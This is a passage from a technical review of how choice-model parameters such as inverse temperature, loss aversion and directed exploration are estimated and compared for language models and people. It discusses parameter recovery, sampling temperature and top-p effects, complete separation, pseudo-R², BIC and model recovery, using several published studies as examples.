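| UCB algorithm | 0.057 | −9.98 | −2.49 |

A second recovery test with 15 runs and a φ of around −4 would have been more relevant to the language models.

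With two machines, the language models that answered without thinking used more random exploration and less directed exploration than people. Thinking generally moved both measures towards the human values, and o3-mini with more thinking went past them. With four drifting machines, thinking raised φ in most cases, but φ stayed negative for every language model. The researchers conclude that language models fail to use directed exploration effectively when conditions change, even though thinking brought their total rewards close to people's in some settings.

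The last row of the table makes the negative φ harder to interpret. The UCB (upper confidence bound) algorithm adds an explicit bonus for machines it has tried less often, so it uses directed exploration by design. Its fitted φ was +1.40 with two machines but −9.98 with four, probably because UCB's bonus grows slowly while a machine is left alone, whereas in the choice model, uncertainty about a drifting machine builds up quickly. UCB directs its exploration toward a different kind of uncertainty from the one S measures, and the language models could be doing the same. It is still reasonable to conclude that they explore poorly in this task, but a negative φ doesn't show that they ignore or avoid what they don't know.

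The researchers also tested an algorithm called ε-greedy, which picks the best machine so far except in a fixed share of rounds, when it picks at random. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, the fitted β fell from 0.111 to 0.012, as it should. But the fitted φ rose from −4.5 to +27.1, although this algorithm never takes uncertainty into account. Most of that change comes from dividing by a very small β, since the product β × φ only changed from about −0.5 to +0.3. The researchers describe their estimates as a projection of the choices onto interpretable parameters, and these tests suggest that the projected β reflects how an algorithm chooses much more reliably than the projected φ does.

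### Refitting 38 players

*Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* tested parameter recovery at each player's fitted values, so the test was not limited to humanlike parameters. In its task, a player samples four buttons and then names the one that is more likely than the others to show red. For each player, the researchers simulated games from the fitted parameters and refitted the model 15 times, using three splits of the data and five starting points. They report that the parameters recover, except for players that choose almost at random.

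The exception is the memory parameter, which sets whether early or late evidence counts for more. Memory affects the final answer only after the model multiplies it by a sharpness parameter, which works like β. If sharpness is zero, the answer doesn't depend on the evidence, so it can't be used to estimate memory. The three most extreme memory estimates, between −1.8 and −2.5, all come from language-model conditions with a sharpness below 0.25.

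Those three conditions also have the highest values among the language models for a third parameter, which sets how strongly evidence guides the sampling of buttons. At a memory of −2.3, the second piece of evidence counts for a tenth as much as the first, and a high sampling parameter can compensate. The combination could be real, but a trade-off between the two parameters during fitting would produce the same pattern of estimates.

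The researchers restricted perseveration to values between 0.05 and 3, and 11 of the 38 fits ended at 0.05. If the true value for these players is zero, the error is trivial, since 0.05 raises the odds of repeating a choice by only 5%. But a player with negative perseveration, which tends to avoid its last choice, would also end up at 0.05, and the bandit study estimated negative values for several thinking models.

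The researchers also varied two parameters at a time and mapped how well each pair of values fitted the choices. A trade-off between the two appears on the map as a long ridge of nearly equal fits. They held the other parameters at their best-fitting values, so the map can miss a trade-off that involves three parameters.

### Better questions

Given the gambling trade-offs, a set of questions could start with gain-only gambles against sure amounts. These help determine ρ from the indifference point and β from how sharply choices change around it. Mixed gambles can then determine λ, because ρ is already known. If the choice model includes γ, the gain gambles need several different probabilities, which the 50:50 questions from Marks and Vollberg don't provide.

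Questions near indifference give the most information about where the indifference point lies. For a given β, a question that splits the answers 50:50 gives about 25 times as much information about that point as one that splits them 99:1. But a question exactly at indifference gives no information about β, since every β predicts 50%. The best questions for estimating β are those where the better option is chosen about 92% of the time, so a good set needs both kinds. Marks and Vollberg used such a mix for their gain-only and loss-only questions. In half of these, the sure amount was close to the gamble's average payout. About 30% allowed a gap of up to 50% between the two, and the rest were easier.

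They also checked whether more data would have helped, by resampling an earlier data set with 60 runs per model. Compared with their smaller designs, using all 60 runs and the full set of questions would have reduced the standard errors by a median of 0.5% of each parameter's value. The largest reduction was 15.9%, for choice parameters of the models that fitted worst. At that point, asking different questions is more useful than collecting more answers.

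A learning task can be designed to force informative choices. The button task makes up to three of the four buttons unavailable in each round. When a player's favourite is missing, its next choice shows whether it follows the evidence or its habits. The task also has two kinds of choice, sampling and final answers, which constrain different parameters. In simulations, reducing the sharpness parameter made only the final answers worse, while reducing the sampling parameter made only the sampling worse.

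### Priors and hierarchical models

When better questions aren't available, the analyst can add information through a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each parameter value is before the analyst sees the data. The program then maximises the likelihood multiplied by the prior. In the three-answer example where every choice favoured the better option, the likelihood kept rising with β. An exponential prior with a mean of 5 gives a best estimate of 2.3 for β, and one with a mean of 10 gives 3.0. Both estimates are finite, but with so few answers they depend heavily on the prior.

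A hierarchical model estimates the prior from the data. It assumes individual players' parameters come from a group distribution, and fits the group and the individuals together. Uncertain estimates move towards the group average. For example, suppose one run alone gives a λ of 3 with a standard error of 1, while the group has an average of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The combined estimate is about 1.56, because the run's data get a weight of only 20%.

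The bandit comparison used a hierarchical model that grouped language-model runs by condition. Runs of the same language model differ little. In the four-machine task, the estimated standard deviation of φ was between 0.08 and 0.31 for the language models and 0.85 for people. When runs vary this little, choosing a hierarchical model over pooling all the runs matters less than it does for people, because the two give nearly the same answer. Treating different language models as one group is riskier, because it would pull the estimates for an unusual language model towards those of the others.

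Neither method can reliably estimate a parameter that isn't identifiable. If all the questions involve only losses, the data determine the product βλ, and the split between β and λ depends on the prior. The program will still report an average and an interval for λ, and both may look reasonable. Refitting with a different prior will reveal the problem, because the estimate of λ will change while the predicted choices stay the same.

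## Sampling settings and near-deterministic choices

The researcher or the company hosting the language model sets the sampling temperature T, which also affects the consistency that β describes. When the model answers in a single token, a change in β can account exactly for the effect of T.

### How T enters β

Suppose the gap between the logits of "A" and "B" equals β times the difference in value. The software divides both logits by T, so:

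P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β / T) × [V(A) − V(B)]))

This is the usual choice rule with β / T in place of β. An analyst who fits the rule to the answers will estimate β / T, but can't separate the network's β from the sampling setting T using the answers alone. The table gives the probability of the option with the larger logit.

| Sampling temperature | Logit gap of 1 | Logit gap of 3 | Fitted inverse temperature |
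|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no finite value |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.998 | 2β |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 | β |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.82 | β / 2 |

Two teams that put the same questions to the same model, one at T = 0.5 and the other at T = 1, should report values of β that differ by a factor of two. As long as both leave β free when fitting, their estimates of curvature (ρ) and loss aversion (λ) should still agree, because ρ and λ help determine the value of each option, while T only rescales the difference between the options' values.

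At T = 0 the software always picks the token with the largest logit, so sampling adds no noise. Hayes and colleagues used that setting and still got finite estimates of β, so most of the inconsistency in those fits must come from choices that the value formula predicts wrongly.

### What top-p does

Many providers offer a second setting, top-p. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p, and samples only from that set. At p = 1 it keeps every token.

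Suppose "A" has a probability of 0.73 and "B" 0.27. With p = 0.9, the software keeps both, and their probabilities stay the same. With p = 0.7, it keeps only "A" and picks it every time. Changing β can't reproduce this effect, because top-p creates a jump in the choice probabilities that a softmax curve can't have. With p = 0.9, for example, the software picks an option with a probability of 0.85 on 85% of calls, but it picks one with a probability of 0.92 on every call.

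With two options and top-p set to 0.5, the most likely token almost always reaches the threshold alone, so the answers are about as deterministic as at temperature 0, even if the researcher has set the temperature to 1.

### When reasoning comes first

The β / T formula fails when the model writes out its reasoning, because T then affects every token of the reasoning. Suppose a model picks the better option only if it gets ten steps of arithmetic right, and at each step it chooses between a correct token and a wrong one. At T = 1, if the wrong token has a 1% chance at each step, the model chooses correctly 90% of the time. At T = 2, the chance of an error at each step rises to 9%, and the chance of ten correct steps falls to 38%. The formula, applied to the original 90%, predicts 75%. Real models sometimes correct their errors, so the drop could also be smaller than the formula predicts.

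This makes it hard to adjust for a difference in temperature afterwards, even when the researcher knows the temperature. Marks and Vollberg requested T = 0.5 for every model, but gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2 accept only T = 1, kimi-k2.5's developer lists its temperature as fixed, and OpenRouter doesn't report the value applied. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that this could contribute to the differences between models. It probably doesn't explain the largest differences. A higher temperature should make choices less consistent, yet gpt-5-nano and gpt-5.2 were among the five models that followed expected value most closely.

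### Sensitivity at five temperatures

Jeff Helzner varied the sampling temperature in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. He tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, on two tasks. In one, the model chose which of several insurance claims to forward for investigation. In the other, it chose among urn gambles that paid between $0 and $3, where some urns had partly unknown contents. Each question offered two to four options from a pool of 30. Each task had about 100 questions, each shown in three orders, which gave about 300 choices at each temperature.

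The language model first wrote an assessment of every claim or gamble, then chose among the assessed options. Helzner converted the assessments into lists of numbers, which the choice model used to estimate how likely each outcome was. His sensitivity parameter is an inverse temperature applied to expected utilities, scaled from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. Differences on that scale are small, so his sensitivity estimates are much larger than the values of β in other studies.

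The table shows how much the estimate changed for each increase of 1 in T.

| Model and task | Change in sensitivity | 90% interval | Probability of a decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

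As temperature rose, GPT-4o's sensitivity fell in both tasks. Claude's estimates showed no clear trend, but this is weak evidence that temperature had no effect. Helzner calculated that the insurance task could reliably detect only a slope of about 36 or more for Claude, so it would probably have missed one as large as GPT-4o's. Claude was also tested only up to a temperature of 1.0, while GPT-4o was tested up to 1.5.

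The estimates for GPT-4o on the urns were 110, 107, 100, 84 and 52 at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. They fell by a factor of 1.9 between 0.7 and 1.5, close to the factor of 2.1 that the β / T formula predicts. The estimates barely fell between 0.3 and 0.7, where the formula predicts a factor of 2.3. The formula gives no finite value at T = 0.

One explanation is that the parameter captures both sampling noise and disagreement between the choices and the fitted utilities. Sampling noise matters most at high temperatures. At low temperatures, most of the remaining inconsistency is disagreement with the fitted utilities, which no sampling setting can remove. However, T also affected the written assessments, so the decline could have started there, and the intervals are wide (74 to 167 at T = 0).

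The prior on sensitivity also helps keep the estimate finite at T = 0. It probably doesn't explain the overall pattern, because Helzner refitted everything with three other priors and the slopes changed little.

### Complete separation

A language model may pick the higher-valued option every time, especially at a low temperature. Statisticians call this complete separation. The likelihood then keeps rising with β, as it did in the three-answer example, and more answers of the same kind don't solve the problem. Suppose a model gives 90 correct answers to questions where the values differ by 1. The likelihood is 0.55 at β = 5 and 0.996 at β = 10, and it cannot exceed 1. The answers therefore rule out low values of β but barely distinguish β = 10 from β = 1,000.

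The reported number then depends on the analyst's upper limit or prior. With an exponential prior, the best estimate for the 90 answers is 6.1 if the prior mean is 5 and 8.4 if it is 50. There is no standard upper limit. The release notes for *hBayesDM 1.2.1*, a widely available fitting package, record a change restricting the parameter to between 0 and 30 in its risk-aversion models. That range isn't directly comparable with the limit of 5 in the two-planet bandit task, because β depends on the units of reward.

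### An estimate at the ceiling

Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 on two versions of the two-planet task. In one, the planets paid out at different rates; in the other, both paid out 25% of the time. The researchers used four sampling settings: T = 0 with top-p at 0.5, T = 1 with top-p at 0.5, T = 1 with top-p at 1, and T = 2 with top-p at 1. Each of the 24 combinations of model, version and setting had 200 runs of 100 trials. The researchers fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model in which both planets start with a value of 0.

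In 22 of the 24 combinations, the average β was above 4.99. The two exceptions were on the unequal planets at T = 2, where the average was 4.986 for DeepSeek and, as noted earlier, far lower for Gemini. The average learning rates were low, between 0.09 and 0.33. Wang and colleagues conclude that the language models learn slowly and choose almost deterministically. They write that the high β on the equal planets reflects "genuine over-determinism in policy rather than a boundary-induced distortion".

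This claim can be checked against the switching rates. Wang and colleagues count a failure as 0, and their reward totals of about 25 per 100 trials on the equal planets imply that a win counts as 1. A planet that gives a win a quarter of the time should have a value of around 0.25, while a planet the model has never visited stays at 0. With β = 5, this gap gives a 78% chance of staying, so the fitted player would switch on about 22% of trials. At T = 0, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. Reproducing that rate with a gap of 0.25 would require a β of about 14, or higher if the gap is smaller just after a loss.

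The repetition is real, but the bound distorts the estimate. The figure of 4.99 mainly shows that the best-fitting value is above 5.

A high β may also be the wrong explanation for the repetition. On the equal planets, roughly two-thirds of the DeepSeek and Gemini runs at T = 0 stayed with a single planet after the opening trials. If a run only ever visits X, Y's value stays at 0 and X's can't fall below 0. Staying on X therefore never counts as a mistake in the fit, and after the first win every visit counts as a choice of the planet with the higher estimated value. This produces complete separation, even if the language model would have answered "X" whatever the outcomes. A model with perseveration could explain such a run with a β of zero.

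The starting values matter here too. If both planets had started at 0.5, X's value would have fallen towards 0.25 while Y's stayed at 0.5. Staying on X would then have meant choosing the lower-valued planet, which no positive β could have accounted for.

Top-p was 0.5 in 12 of the 24 combinations, which makes a choice between two tokens nearly deterministic regardless of the model. This doesn't explain the low switching rates, because a deterministic player could also switch after every loss. But those 12 combinations can't show whether a model would choose consistently without that setting.

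Wang and colleagues also argue that raising the temperature mainly changes how the behaviour looks, while the underlying strategy persists. The limit on β could make the strategy appear to persist. If β were 30 at T = 1, it would fall to 15 at T = 2, but the fitted value would be about 5 both times.

DeepSeek's raw choices changed at T = 2, even though its fitted β remained at the ceiling. After the opening trials on the equal planets, the models generally stayed after 96% to 99% of losses, but DeepSeek at T = 2 stayed after only 85%. Halving the logit gaps that correspond to 96% and 99% gives 83% and 91%, so DeepSeek's choices changed by about as much as the β / T formula predicts.

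Wang and colleagues also checked how reliably the parameters distinguished one run from another, and one result fits poorly with the claim that the boundary caused no distortion. On the equal planets, the reliability of β was close to zero, which they attribute to the large number of estimates at the ceiling. A related problem arose in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), where the estimates for language-model runs were so similar that an analysis based on differences between players could be interpreted only for the human players.

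In the other passage, on future work, Wang and colleagues say that adding perseveration, occasional random errors or a response to uncertainty may reveal whether the ceiling reflects real determinism or a misspecified model. This is the better reading of their results. A quick first check would be to raise the limit from 5 to 30, refit, and see whether the estimates rise with it, which would mean the limit had been setting them.

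### A screen for loss aversion

Near-deterministic choices leave λ uncertain in a different way. Suppose ρ is 1 and a model accepts every mixed gamble in which the gain is larger than the loss and declines all the others, including ties. Any λ between 1 and the smallest ratio of gain to loss that it accepted predicts all of its answers. With the amounts that Marks and Vollberg used, the smallest such ratio comes from a gain of 10 and a loss of 9. Every λ between 1 and 1.11 would therefore fit equally well, and the point estimate within that range would have little meaning.

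Marks and Vollberg screen for near-deterministic choices. If the fitted model predicts at least 98% of the choices correctly, they put λ in parentheses and don't interpret it. They applied the screen to gpt-5-nano and kimi-k2.5, the two language models they ran in every condition. All of the gambling data passed, with accuracies between 76% and 95%. In the stock-trading task, only kimi-k2.5 with memory passed, out of six combinations of language model and condition.

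The 98% threshold is a matter of judgement, and accuracy depends on the questions as well as the model. Adding easy questions would raise accuracy without changing how the model decides. The screen can also discard useful information. A loss-aversion range of 1 to 1.11 can't show whether a model is very slightly loss-averse, but it rules out the human estimate of 2.25. Researchers could report that range instead of a point estimate in parentheses.

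### A setting outside the model

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, question whether answer frequencies can reveal anything about a model's internal state. Researchers sometimes measure a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times. If 95 of 100 answers agree, they infer that the model is about 95% confident. But the user chooses the sampling temperature, and a different temperature would produce a different frequency from the same network. If a language model does have a degree of confidence, it should be encoded in the network's weights, so a measure that changes with an outside setting can't be reliable.

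The same objection applies to β. It is weaker for λ and ρ, at least for one-token answers, because changing T doesn't alter those parameters.

Keeling and Street also reply that the temperature used in training, typically 1, isn't arbitrary, because training adjusted the weights to make the probabilities at that temperature good predictions of the next token. Setting top-p to 1 leaves those probabilities intact. A β estimated from token probabilities at T = 1 would therefore avoid the part of the objection about the experimenter's settings.

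Keeling and Street note that models assign probabilities to tokens, whereas confidence is about claims, and it is unclear how to combine the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "probably" into one number. This matters less for a gamble with options labelled A and B. Their concern that rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the probabilities applies to gambles just as much. They also see no established reason why answer frequencies should track confidence, even at the right sampling settings.

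An auditor may have little use for the training temperature. A trading agent runs at whatever temperature its provider has set, so a β measured at that temperature is more relevant for predicting what the agent will do with customers' money.

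## Comparing models by pseudo-R², BIC and simulated behaviour

Fitted parameters are worth interpreting only if the formula describes the choices well, and better than simpler explanations do. The usual score for a single formula is McFadden's pseudo-R²:

pseudo-R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted formula) / (log-likelihood of a baseline)

The baseline is a cruder formula, often one that gives each of two options a probability of 0.5. The score is 0 if the fitted formula does no better than the baseline, and it approaches 1 as the probabilities the fitted formula assigns to the observed answers approach 1.

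### What a perfect formula scores

Suppose a language model takes the gamble 70% of the time when it sees a certain question. The best possible prediction is 70%, which gives an average log-likelihood of 0.7 × ln(0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3) = −0.611 per answer. Predicting 50% gives ln(0.5) = −0.693. The highest pseudo-R² any formula could reach on that question is therefore 1 − 0.611/0.693, or 0.12.

| How the answers split | Score of a perfect formula against a coin flip |
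|---|---|
| 60/40 | 0.03 |
| 70/30 | 0.12 |
| 80/20 | 0.28 |
| 90/10 | 0.53 |
| 95/5 | 0.71 |

A pseudo-R² of 0.12 can therefore come from an excellent formula for variable choices or a poor one for consistent choices. The sampling temperature T also changes the highest possible score, even with the same network and questions. If the logits of "A" and "B" always differ by 1, a perfect formula scores 0.16 at T = 1 and 0.47 at T = 0.5.

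The choice of baseline matters just as much. If a language model picks the sure amount 90% of the time whatever the question, a formula that always predicts 90% has a pseudo-R² of 0.53 against a coin flip, even though it ignores the amounts. The same formula scores 0 against a base-rate baseline, which predicts the overall share of each answer.

Marks and Vollberg used the base rate as their baseline, and their pseudo-R² scores still reached 0.81. A coin flip would have been much easier to beat for llama-4-maverick, which turned down most gambles, good or bad. If it took around 27% of them overall, a formula that always predicted 27% would have scored about 0.16 against a coin flip. Always guessing the sure option would have been right almost three times in four, so high accuracy can be just as misleading.

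### Passing the thresholds

Wang and colleagues, who used the lottery lists, calculated pseudo-R² relative to a coin-flip baseline. They required a pseudo-R² of at least 0.10 and a mean absolute error of at most 0.20. The error is the average gap between the predicted and observed rates of choosing the safer lottery. They cite McFadden for these standards. In 1977 he described pseudo-R² values between 0.2 and 0.4 as an excellent fit and warned that they run much lower than the R² of ordinary regression. He was writing about how people choose between ways of travelling, not about language models, whose randomness can be adjusted with a temperature setting.

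The last column of the table, calculated from the two fit scores, gives the lowest score that a formula matching every observed choice rate could have reached. A prediction that misses by d loses at least 2 × d² of log-likelihood per answer, so a large average error means the fit left a lot unexplained.

| Language model | λ | Pseudo-R² | Mean absolute error | A perfect formula would score at least |
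|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.092 | 0.332 | 0.41 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.132 | 0.155 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 0.116 | 0.047 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 0.067 | 0.257 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 0.225 | 0.161 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 4.00 | 0.206 | 0.115 | 0.24 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.50 | 0.225 | 0.134 | 0.28 |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have similar pseudo-R² values for opposite reasons. Llama's answers followed a regular pattern that prospect theory did not fit. Qwen's answers were variable, but the prospect-theory formula matched how often it gave each answer to within five percentage points on average.

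Qwen2.5-7B therefore passes both tests, with λ at the lower limit of 0.01 and γ at 3.645. Taken literally, that γ means a 10% chance counts as about one in 4,000. At the fitted values, the formula predicts that Qwen takes the safer lottery about 67% of the time in every question of the first list, whether the large prize is $68 or $1,700. Since the average error is so small, Qwen probably answered roughly that way. The extreme γ fits because it removes the prize from the formula, so it is better read as insensitivity to the prize than as an attitude to small chances. Going by the fitted probabilities, a baseline that always predicted Qwen's overall rate of safe choices would have scored about 0.06, about half of the 0.116.

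GPT-5-Mini passes too, with λ at the upper limit of 4.00. A passing score is a reason to examine the parameters, but it doesn't show that they measure what their names suggest. Wang and colleagues compared prospect theory only with a coin-flip baseline, and they don't claim that it beats other decision models.

### Charging for parameters

An extra parameter can only raise the best likelihood or leave it unchanged, so the likelihood alone always favours the larger of two nested formulas. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC) correct for this by adding a charge for each parameter. If k is the number of parameters, n the number of choices and ln L the log-likelihood:

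AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 ln L

Lower values are better for both. A third method is to fit each formula to some of the choices and compute the log-likelihood of the rest. This needs no explicit penalty for extra parameters, because a parameter that fitted only noise in the first set will usually make predictions of the second set worse.

In this invented example, one run has answered 90 questions, and another 90 questions serve as held-out data. The smaller choice model has three parameters, and the larger one adds a fourth for perseveration.

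| | Three parameters | Four parameters | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | −40.0 | −38.2 | four |
| AIC | 86.0 | 84.4 | four |
| BIC | 93.5 | 94.4 | three |
| Log-likelihood of 90 held-out answers | −42.6 | −42.9 | three |

The extra parameter improves the fit by 3.6 points. AIC adds a penalty of 2 points for it and BIC adds ln(90), or about 4.5, so AIC favours the formula with the extra parameter and BIC favours the one without it. AIC is meant to estimate how well a formula would predict new choices of the same kind. BIC approximates the probability of the choices under each formula, averaged over its possible parameter values. The BIC difference of 0.9 corresponds to odds of only about 1.6 to 1, so with the criteria also disagreeing, these data don't justify choosing either formula.

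### What cheap answers do to BIC

Suppose the researcher collects 30 runs like this one and fits the pooled 2,700 answers. If every run behaves alike, the larger formula's advantage in log-likelihood grows from 1.8 to 54, but the penalty for its extra parameter rises only from 4.5 to 7.9. The larger formula now has the better BIC by 100 points, which would correspond to odds of more than 10²¹ to 1 in its favor.

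The language model's behaviour is the same in both cases, and the extra parameter raises the predicted probability of a typical answer by about 2% in each. Collecting more answers makes it more certain that this small advantage is real for these questions, but doesn't make the advantage larger. With the 8,960 answers that Wang and colleagues collected per condition, BIC would favour adding a parameter that raised the probability of a typical answer by 0.05%. Authors should report the improvement per choice next to any large difference in BIC.

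The odds are also too high if the answers aren't independent. If answers to the same question are modestly correlated, as assumed earlier, the 2,700 answers carry only as much information as 690 independent ones, and the 100-point difference shrinks to about 21. Hayes and colleagues also pooled 30 runs each time they compared the eight models, so some of their rankings may be less certain than the BIC values suggest.

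Marks and Vollberg calculated an interval for each difference in BIC by resampling whole runs. In one comparison, they tested formulas based on money against one based on feelings, which valued each outcome using a curve fitted to the same run's feeling ratings. For kimi-k2.5 with its earlier answers in the prompt, the feelings formula beat the best pooled money formula by 408 BIC points, with a 95% interval from 258 to 563.

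The feelings formula's advantage may show only that the runs differed from one another, not that the reported feelings guided the choices. The money formulas had one set of parameters for all 30 runs, while the feelings formula had a separate curve for each run. Those curves didn't add to its parameter count because they were fitted to the ratings, not the choices. When Marks and Vollberg fitted prospect theory to each run separately, the feelings formula no longer had an advantage. In the stock-trading task, the corresponding advantage was 183 points, and the interval included zero.

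### Which choices to hold out

Held-out data show whether a model can predict answers to new questions only if they include questions that weren't in the training data. Suppose an analyst splits the 256 answers to each lottery question at random, fits a formula to half of them and tests it on the other half. A table listing the observed choice rate for each of the 35 questions would score almost perfectly on this test, but it couldn't predict the answers to a 36th question.

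The analyst should therefore hold out whole questions. Even this test can be too easy, because neighbouring questions in a lottery list differ only in the size of one prize, and a formula can interpolate between them. Holding out a whole list is a harder test, but if the third list is held out, the remaining data cannot determine λ. A larger set of mixed gambles would avoid this problem.

To test whether a formula carries over to another prompt wording, the analyst has to hold out a wording. In the Marks and Vollberg data, holding out runs would test new questions but not new wordings. In a learning task, holding out entire runs or blocks is safer than removing scattered trials, because later choices depend on those trials.

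### One set of choices, one way of scoring

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared three formulas on a task that 764 people had already done. The player picks one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations give more points (25 at location 5, 81 at location 9) but carry a higher risk of a predator attack, which takes away 10 points. After 120 trials alone, the player does 60 with a partner, and the midpoint of their two choices decides the outcome for both. The 800 artificial players were all Llama-3.3-70B, prompted to be cautious, neutral or bold.

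The "as-if-individual" formula ignores the partner. The "social influence" formula allows the player's appetite for risk to change when they are paired, and the "other-regarding" formula adds a weight w on the location the player expects the partner to choose. Okada and colleagues fitted each formula to each player separately and counted how often each one had the lowest BIC.

| Formula | Parameters | Mean BIC, Llama | Mean BIC, people | Wins, Llama | Wins, people |
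|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-regarding | 4 | 416.8 | 630.1 | 53% | 68% |
| Social influence | 4 | 435.4 | 656.3 | 29% | 21% |
| As-if-individual | 3 | 450.5 | 674.0 | 18% | 11% |

With 180 choices per player, BIC adds a penalty of ln(180), or 5.2 points, for each parameter. For Llama, the average gap of 33.7 between the other-regarding and as-if-individual formulas is therefore a 38.9-point improvement in fit minus 5.2 for the extra parameter. BIC values are lower for Llama than for people mainly because Llama's choices were easier to predict. This difference doesn't favour any theory, because BIC can only rank formulas fitted to the same choices.

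If w is zero, the other-regarding formula is identical to the as-if-individual one, which then wins because it has one fewer parameter. The estimate of w was exactly zero for 17% of the Llama players, so these players probably account for most of the 18% for whom the as-if-individual formula won.

The human column needed a correction because the published human fits had stored the likelihoods of the two alternative formulas under different schemes. When Okada and colleagues recomputed everything under one scheme, the share of people best described by the other-regarding formula fell from 90% to 68%. With the original numbers, that share would have exceeded Llama's by 37 percentage points instead of 15, and the extra 22 points would have come from the inconsistent schemes.

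Small inconsistencies can cause this kind of error. If one formula's likelihood leaves out the first trial because there is no history yet, its BIC falls by up to 4.4 points for a random choice among nine locations, which is nearly the penalty for one parameter. Analysts can catch such errors by checking that every formula gives the same likelihood when its parameters make all choices equally probable.

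The other-regarding formula ranked first for both people and Llama, but that doesn't show they compromised in the same way. People adjusted their next choice to the gap between themselves and their partner, and to the partner's last move. Llama responded about a fifth as strongly to the gap and showed no detectable response to the last move. The formulas summarise the partner's overall influence but, as Okada and colleagues acknowledge, don't capture how it develops from trial to trial.

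### Counting winners across runs

Adding up BIC values across participants assumes that one formula describes everyone, and a few unusual participants can then decide the result. If BIC favours formula A by 4 points for each of nine participants and formula B by 60 points for a tenth, the total favours B by 24 points. Random-effects comparison instead assumes that each participant follows one of the candidate formulas, with the proportion following each one unknown. It estimates these proportions, and in this example it would find A more common. Researchers usually report the protected exceedance probability, which is the probability that a formula is more common than any other, after allowing for the possibility that the apparent differences are due to chance.

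*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* applied this method to rock-paper-scissors played against algorithms that looked zero, one or two steps ahead. ToMk, a formula in which the player reasons about what the opponent expects, best described GPT-5's choices. CHASE, a related formula in which the player works out how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking, best described people's choices. The exceedance probability was 1.00 in both cases.

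Before the penalty for parameters, CHASE fitted GPT-5's choices about as well as ToMk. CHASE has five parameters and ToMk has three, so over 120 choices BIC would penalise CHASE by an extra 9.6 points per participant. A small preference like this, repeated across 188 similar participants, is enough to push the exceedance probability to 1.00. That value means one model almost certainly wins in more participants, though its margin in each may be very small. The researchers still used CHASE to interpret GPT-5's individual trials, because it tracks beliefs about the opponent from trial to trial.

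Random-effects comparison assumes a mixed population, which suits people better than repeated runs of one language model. The 188 participants were all GPT-5 with the same prompt, and each combined three separate runs, one per opponent. If different formulas had ranked first in different runs, chance would have been a more likely reason than a mixture of strategies. For one language model with one prompt, it makes more sense to fit the runs together and resample them to see how stable the ranking is. Random-effects comparison becomes useful when the participants are different language models.

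Prompts can create variety, as the personas did for Llama, and the shares of wins then depend on the mix of personas. In the Llama study, the average partner weight was 0.39 for pairs of cautious and neutral players and 0.00 for pairs of bold and neutral players. A different mix would probably have changed the 53%.

### Can the comparison find the right formula?

Model recovery tests the comparison itself. The analyst simulates choices from each candidate formula in turn, fits all the candidates to every simulated data set, and counts how often the formula that produced the data wins. These invented results are for two learning formulas that are easy to confuse:

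| Formula that produced the choices | Unequal learning rates wins | Perseveration wins |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal learning rates | 95% | 5% |
| Perseveration | 40% | 60% |

The researcher needs to read the columns, even though the first row looks excellent. If both formulas were equally plausible beforehand and the one with unequal rates wins on the real data, the probability that it produced the choices is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.40), or 70%. A win for perseveration would be much more convincing, at 92%. Wilson and Collins recommend reporting both how often a formula wins when it produced the choices and how likely it is to have produced them when it wins, because a formula that wins too easily will also win when the other one produced the choices.

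The simulations should match the real study's number of trials and, as in parameter recovery, its fitted parameter values, because two formulas that are easy to tell apart using a typical person's choices may be impossible to tell apart using those of a language model that almost never switches. Good parameter recovery doesn't show that two formulas can be told apart. In the rock-paper-scissors study, recovery was good to excellent for the winning formulas, so the parameters of ToMk can be estimated if ToMk is correct, but CHASE might still produce nearly the same choices.

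### Simulating the winner

Model comparison can only choose among the candidates it includes, even when model recovery is perfect. In *The Importance of Falsification in Computational Cognitive Modeling* (2017), Stefano Palminteri, Valentin Wyart and Etienne Koechlin argued that researchers should also simulate the winning model and try to reject it. A model that can't produce the behaviour the study set out to explain is the wrong explanation, however much better it scored than its rivals. The usual method is a posterior predictive check, which simulates many data sets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one.

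The mentalization study's other game shows why this is necessary. The player, as an employee, chooses to work or shirk, and an algorithm, as the employer, chooses whether to inspect. The player does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. The researchers fitted four formulas to 150 rounds per player. Reinforcement learning tracks only the player's own rewards. Fictitious play tracks how often the employer inspects, and influence play also allows for the effect of the player's choices on the employer. The fourth, a reference formula, involves no learning and gives each player a constant probability of working.

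They compared the formulas by estimating how well each predicts choices left out of the fit. They then simulated each winning formula 2,000 times, with each run generating its own history, and accepted a statistic if more than 97.5% of the simulated averages fell within 0.05 of the observed average. In the "prediction" prompts, they asked the language model to predict the employer's move before choosing.

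| Player | Winning formula | Rounds worked: observed | Rounds worked: simulated | Rounds switched: observed | Rounds switched: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | influence play | 34% | 35% | 46% | 48% |
| DeepSeek | reinforcement learning | 1% | 66% | 0.4% | 7% |
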